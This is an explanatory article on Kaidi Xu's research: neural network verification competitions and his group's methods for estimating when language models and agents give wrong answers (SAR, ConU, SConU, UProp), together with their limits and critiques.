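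The rules for checking counterexamples can change the results. On one set of 200 image problems in 2025, a program called NNV returned 190 proofs and scored highest under the strict rules, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of the proofs turned out to be wrong. NNV's score for the set fell to zero, and α,β-CROWN's rose to the full 1,600.

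For 2026, the organizers fixed the software used for checking and stopped accepting counterexamples even slightly outside the perturbation set. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on rounding.

The α,β-CROWN team has also built a test set, SoundnessBench, from networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A verifier that claims to prove one of these networks safe must be wrong. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer in 2026 came on this set, but it may not have been a false proof, because the organizers also count missing counterexamples as wrong answers.

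Errors can go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answers. In 2026, a program called ACT returned proofs for all 200 Transformer problems and got the top score, with α,β-CROWN far behind at 123. The α,β-CROWN team had removed the images for which an attack succeeded, so a false proof was unlikely to be detected. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organizers' long-term aim is for every verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

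### What the perturbation set leaves out

A proof for small pixel changes does not cover physical attacks such as Xu's T-shirt. Researchers have therefore described more realistic changes mathematically. One set of competition problems covers every image that an indoor robot's camera could record as it moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in 2026. But the movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a real robot's camera would move.

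Verification is more convincing for small networks with few inputs, where the perturbation set can cover a large part of the situations that matter. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system (the name is unrelated to Kaidi Xu). Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommends a turn. The properties to be proved cover whole ranges of these numbers, so they apply to many encounters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

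## The Drexel group and estimating when a language model is wrong

Xu's doctoral work dealt with inputs that someone has changed, or might change, to fool a network. But a language model can also hallucinate, giving a false answer to an ordinary question, and users often cannot tell because it reads as smoothly as a true one. At Drexel, Xu's group took up uncertainty quantification so that a user or a program would know which answers to check.

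### Students, grants and honours

Drexel University describes Xu's main interest as security problems in AI, with side interests in compressing and explaining networks. The description leaves out language models, although they were one of the group's main subjects from 2023.

Xu names one PhD student on his homepage, Jinhao Duan. Duan's early papers with him include a 2023 study of whether an outsider can tell which pictures an image generator was trained on. Duan then led much of the group's work on uncertainty. In May 2024 Drexel's computing college gave Xu its Faculty Research Excellence Award and Duan the student equivalent. Duan still listed Drexel as his affiliation in June 2025.

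Xu announced three grants from the US National Science Foundation. Two came in September 2023, one for the power-grid project with Ren Wang and one for using deep learning to guide the making of solid materials. The materials project is about Gibbs free energy, a quantity chemists use to predict which reactions can happen. The third grant, in March 2024, was for deep learning in transit systems.

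In *Towards Verified Robustness and Safety in Power System-Informed Neural Networks*, Xu (2024) justified the power-grid project by the risk that disturbances or attacks could mislead the grid's neural networks and cause outages. The same grant helped fund the group's best-known paper on language models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also paid for part of it, and Bhavya Kailkhura, a researcher there, is a co-author.

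Xu also shared the best paper award at GenAI4Health, a workshop on generative AI in health care at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. City University of Hong Kong lists the award without naming the paper. He helped organize the next GenAI4Health workshop, in Philadelphia in March 2025. That year he appeared on Stanford's list of the world's top 2% of scientists. The list ranks people by a formula based on citations, which doesn't measure whether their results are right.

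### Weighting the words that matter

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability p for each one. The number −log p is small for a very likely token and large for an unlikely one. The simplest uncertainty scores sum or average −log p over the whole answer.

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, noticed that most of the total can come from words that hardly matter. If the question is what we call the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the model answers "density of an object", only "density" carries the meaning, but "of" may contribute most of the uncertainty. Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn, and a smaller network rates how similar the shortened answer is to the full one. The relevance Rᵢ of a token is 1 minus this similarity. The score for the answer is

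Σ (−log p(zᵢ)) × Rᵢ / (R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where zᵢ is the i-th token. Suppose three tokens have values of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.3 for −log p. Their plain average is 0.8. If the relevance weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score is 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.27 = 0.375, because the model was unsure only about an unimportant word. If the first token is the important one and the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score rises to 1.82, while the plain average stays at 0.8.

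SAR also has the model answer the same question five or ten times, and lowers the uncertainty of answers that resemble the others. For an answer sⱼ it computes

E(sⱼ) = −log( p(sⱼ) + (1/t) Σ g(sⱼ, sₖ) p(sₖ) )

where the sum runs over the other answers, g is the similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is a constant. The final score is the average of E over all the answers. Duan and colleagues set t to 0.001, which multiplies the agreement term by a thousand, so the answer's own probability usually counts for very little.

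They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of right from wrong answers. The averages below are for four chat models on two collections of trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy, an earlier method by Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

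| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
| Sum over tokens | 0.675 |
| SAR, relevance weights only | 0.678 |
| SAR, agreement between answers only | 0.727 |
| SAR, both | 0.724 |

The relevance weights give the paper its title, but most of the gain came from agreement between answers. The weights improved on the plain average by about three points but made almost no improvement on the sum, and adding them to the agreement term slightly lowered the result. They helped more with OPT-30b, an older model. On questions about short passages, the weights and the agreement term each scored 0.723 alone and 0.748 together.

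An AUROC of 0.724 means that when a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the wrong answer looks more certain 28% of the time. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, SAR scored only between 0.598 and 0.635. Duan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. This test is rough and can reject a good paraphrase.

SAR also has trouble with medical vocabulary, because language models split rare words into several tokens and SAR may rate one token as important and the next as irrelevant. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) therefore rates whole words and gives every token in a word the same relevance. Zhiyuan Wang of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China led the work with Xiaoshuang Shi, Xu's co-author since Xu's time in Florida. Xu is the last author of the paper, which appeared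 in a journal in 2025.

They tested the method on five collections of medical questions with models of about 7 billion parameters. On PubMedQA, its AUROC was 4.99 points higher than SAR's. When they had a model answer several times and kept the answer with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy on COVID-QA rose by 6.36 points. The team chose both figures as highlights, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

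### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

A doctor cannot tell from a score of 0.375 how often answers with that score are wrong. Conformal prediction, an older statistical technique, provides an error rate by testing the scores on questions with known answers. In *ConU*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied it to free-form answers from models that give access only to their output text. The user gets a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability.

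The model first answers the question several times, and the software groups the answers by meaning. The uncertainty of an answer y is

U(y) = 1 − λF(y) − (1 − λ) × (1/K) Σ S(y, yₖ) F(yₖ)

Here F is the share of answers that have a given meaning, K is the number of different meanings, S is the similarity between two answers, and λ is 0.5. Suppose seven out of ten answers are "Paris" and three are "Lyon", and their similarity is 0.2. Then "Paris" has an uncertainty of 0.46 and "Lyon" has an uncertainty of 0.74.

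To find the threshold, the researchers take N calibration questions, compute the uncertainty of the correct answer to each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and a target of 10%, it is the 90th score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. The set contains every sampled answer that scores at or below the threshold. In the example, the set contains only "Paris" if the threshold is 0.6, and both cities if it is 0.8.

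The guarantee holds because the correct answer to the new question is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, and 90 of those 100 positions fall within the threshold. This works only if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Questions drawn at random from one collection are exchangeable, but a new question on a different subject is usually not exchangeable with them.

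Wang and colleagues tested seven models on four collections of questions, with a 10% error target. The sets contained a correct answer at least 90% of the time in all 28 combinations of model and collection. The average set size ranged from 1.03 answers, for a large model on trivia, to 4.28, for a small model on medical questions.

However, the guarantee also assumes that at least one of the sampled answers is correct, which the team concedes it cannot check in real use. If a weak model's samples include a correct answer for only 80% of questions, the sets contain a correct answer for about 72% of all questions, not 90%.

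*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with Xu and Shi as corresponding authors, dealt with both assumptions. It first showed that the guarantee can fail badly when the subject changes. With calibration questions from psychology and an error target of 28%, the sets missed the correct answer to 83% of mathematics questions.

Their remedy is to test whether a new question fits the calibration questions and to refuse to answer if it does not. If uᵢ is the model's overall uncertainty on calibration question i, and u is its uncertainty on the new question, the test computes

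p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uᵢ ≥ u) / (N + 1)

If only one of 99 calibration questions is as uncertain as the new one, p is 2/100, so a system that rejects values below 0.05 would decline to answer. With this filter, the error rate on mathematics fell from 83% to 15%. Error rates for some other pairs of subjects still slightly exceeded the target until the team also stopped counting calibration questions whose own sets missed the correct answer.

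SConU also keeps calibration questions that the model never answers correctly, which ConU leaves out. If 27 of 99 questions are of this kind, no threshold can guarantee an error rate below 27/100. The minimum for the model in the psychology test was about 27%, which is why the target was 28%. That target is less impressive than ConU's 90% but more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

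The improved error rates apply only to questions that pass the filter, so a user also needs to know how many questions the filter rejects. The filter catches only questions on which the model is unusually uncertain, so a question from an unfamiliar subject can still pass if the model is confident and wrong.

### Agents that take many steps

Duan and Xu next turned to agents, language models that carry out tasks by taking one action after another. An early mistake can affect every later step, even if each later decision looks certain. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of the decision yₜ at step t into two parts:

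H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x)

H is the uncertainty and x is the task. The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second part, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from those decisions.

Suppose an agent picks one of two files at random and then always edits the file it picked. The formula gives the second step one bit of uncertainty inherited from the first, as much as in a coin toss, even though the agent seems certain if we look only at the second step.

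Adding up the steps this way gives two bits of uncertainty, but the whole run contains only one, because the first choice determines the second. Duan and colleagues state a theorem that their sum converges to the run's total uncertainty, but the theorem cannot be right in a case like this. UProp may still be useful, because a warning score only has to rank risky runs above safe ones.

An exact calculation would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead runs the task ten times and samples ten possible decisions at each step, so a five-step task requires 500 sampled decisions. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives to earlier decisions differ. Repeating a task is risky when the agent can send emails or delete files.

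On Linux operating system tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, against 0.748 for the best older method. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of the field, credits UProp with a basis in information theory. It also describes the environment as a dominant source of uncertainty for agents. UProp leaves this source out because its formulas assume that the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions. A website that changes between visits would break this assumption.

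A simpler approach is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this can mislead. If an agent succeeds at each of 20 independent steps with probability 0.9 but puts its confidence at 0.95, the product is 36%, while the true chance of success is 12%. Real steps are not independent. A run that has gone well so far is likely to continue well, which makes the product too low. This error and the agent's overconfidence can partly cancel, so a plausible product is weak evidence that the confidence in each step is right.

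### Research since the move to Hong Kong

Xu advertised two postdoctoral posts and five PhD places in Hong Kong for autumn 2026, so he is building an almost entirely new group. Conferences accepted five of his papers in January 2026, but much of this work probably began at Drexel.

One example is his 2026 paper on safety alignment, which describes a way to make a language model safer by contrasting safe and harmful distributions, meaning the words the model would favour under opposite instructions. According to dblp, Xu and several of the same co-authors posted a paper on this idea in June 2024. Other work from his last year at Drexel includes MedHallu, a test of how well software detects false medical statements by language models, and DynaCode, a test of how well models write programs of varying complexity.

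### Confident errors

All the methods above except the relevance weights depend on how much a model's answers vary. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a basic mistake in their ICML position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. They say the usual methods sort answers into groups and measure how tightly the answers cluster, which shows whether a model is consistent but not whether it is right. If a model answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten when the correct answer is "Paris", the methods report almost no uncertainty.

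Chen and colleagues include methods that combine token probabilities with repeated sampling, as SAR does. The objection applies well to SAR, since most of its gain came from agreement between answers. ConU's score depends even more directly on grouping answers by meaning.

They also found that three common methods differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. Any two methods shared only about 15% to 37% of the science questions that each ranked in its most uncertain 10%. So either some of the methods miss many of the doubtful questions, or the methods measure different things.

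Chen and colleagues argue that, for safety, uncertainty scores should help users identify wrong answers. For research on how models work, they accept the opposing view that uncertainty should describe what a model believes. On that view, a model that firmly believes something false should get a low uncertainty score. Chen and colleagues add that researchers already judge their scores by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones, as Duan and colleagues did with AUROC.

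The AUROC figures show that agreement between answers helps predict whether they are correct. That may not be enough in practice, because an average over many questions can hide confident errors, the ones a user is least likely to check. Chen and colleagues therefore propose testing how many of these errors a method catches while raising almost no false alarms.

They recommend conformal prediction, partly because it uses known correct answers. If a method often assigns low uncertainty to wrong answers and high uncertainty to right ones, the threshold has to rise and the sets grow, which exposes the problem. This supports the direction Xu and his co-authors took with ConU and SConU. But the sets in both methods contain only answers the model has produced. If all ten samples are "Lyon" and the correct answer is "Paris", no threshold can add "Paris" to the set. SConU counts such failures in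 its minimum error rate, but it cannot identify which new questions they will affect.

A more direct response is to look inside the model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong answer, while its internal state still shows signs of uncertainty. This is only one example, and reading such signals usually requires access to the model and training on labelled examples. Duan and Xu had tried something similar in March 2025 with TruthPrInt, which uses the internal states of models that describe pictures to stop them from mentioning objects that are not there.
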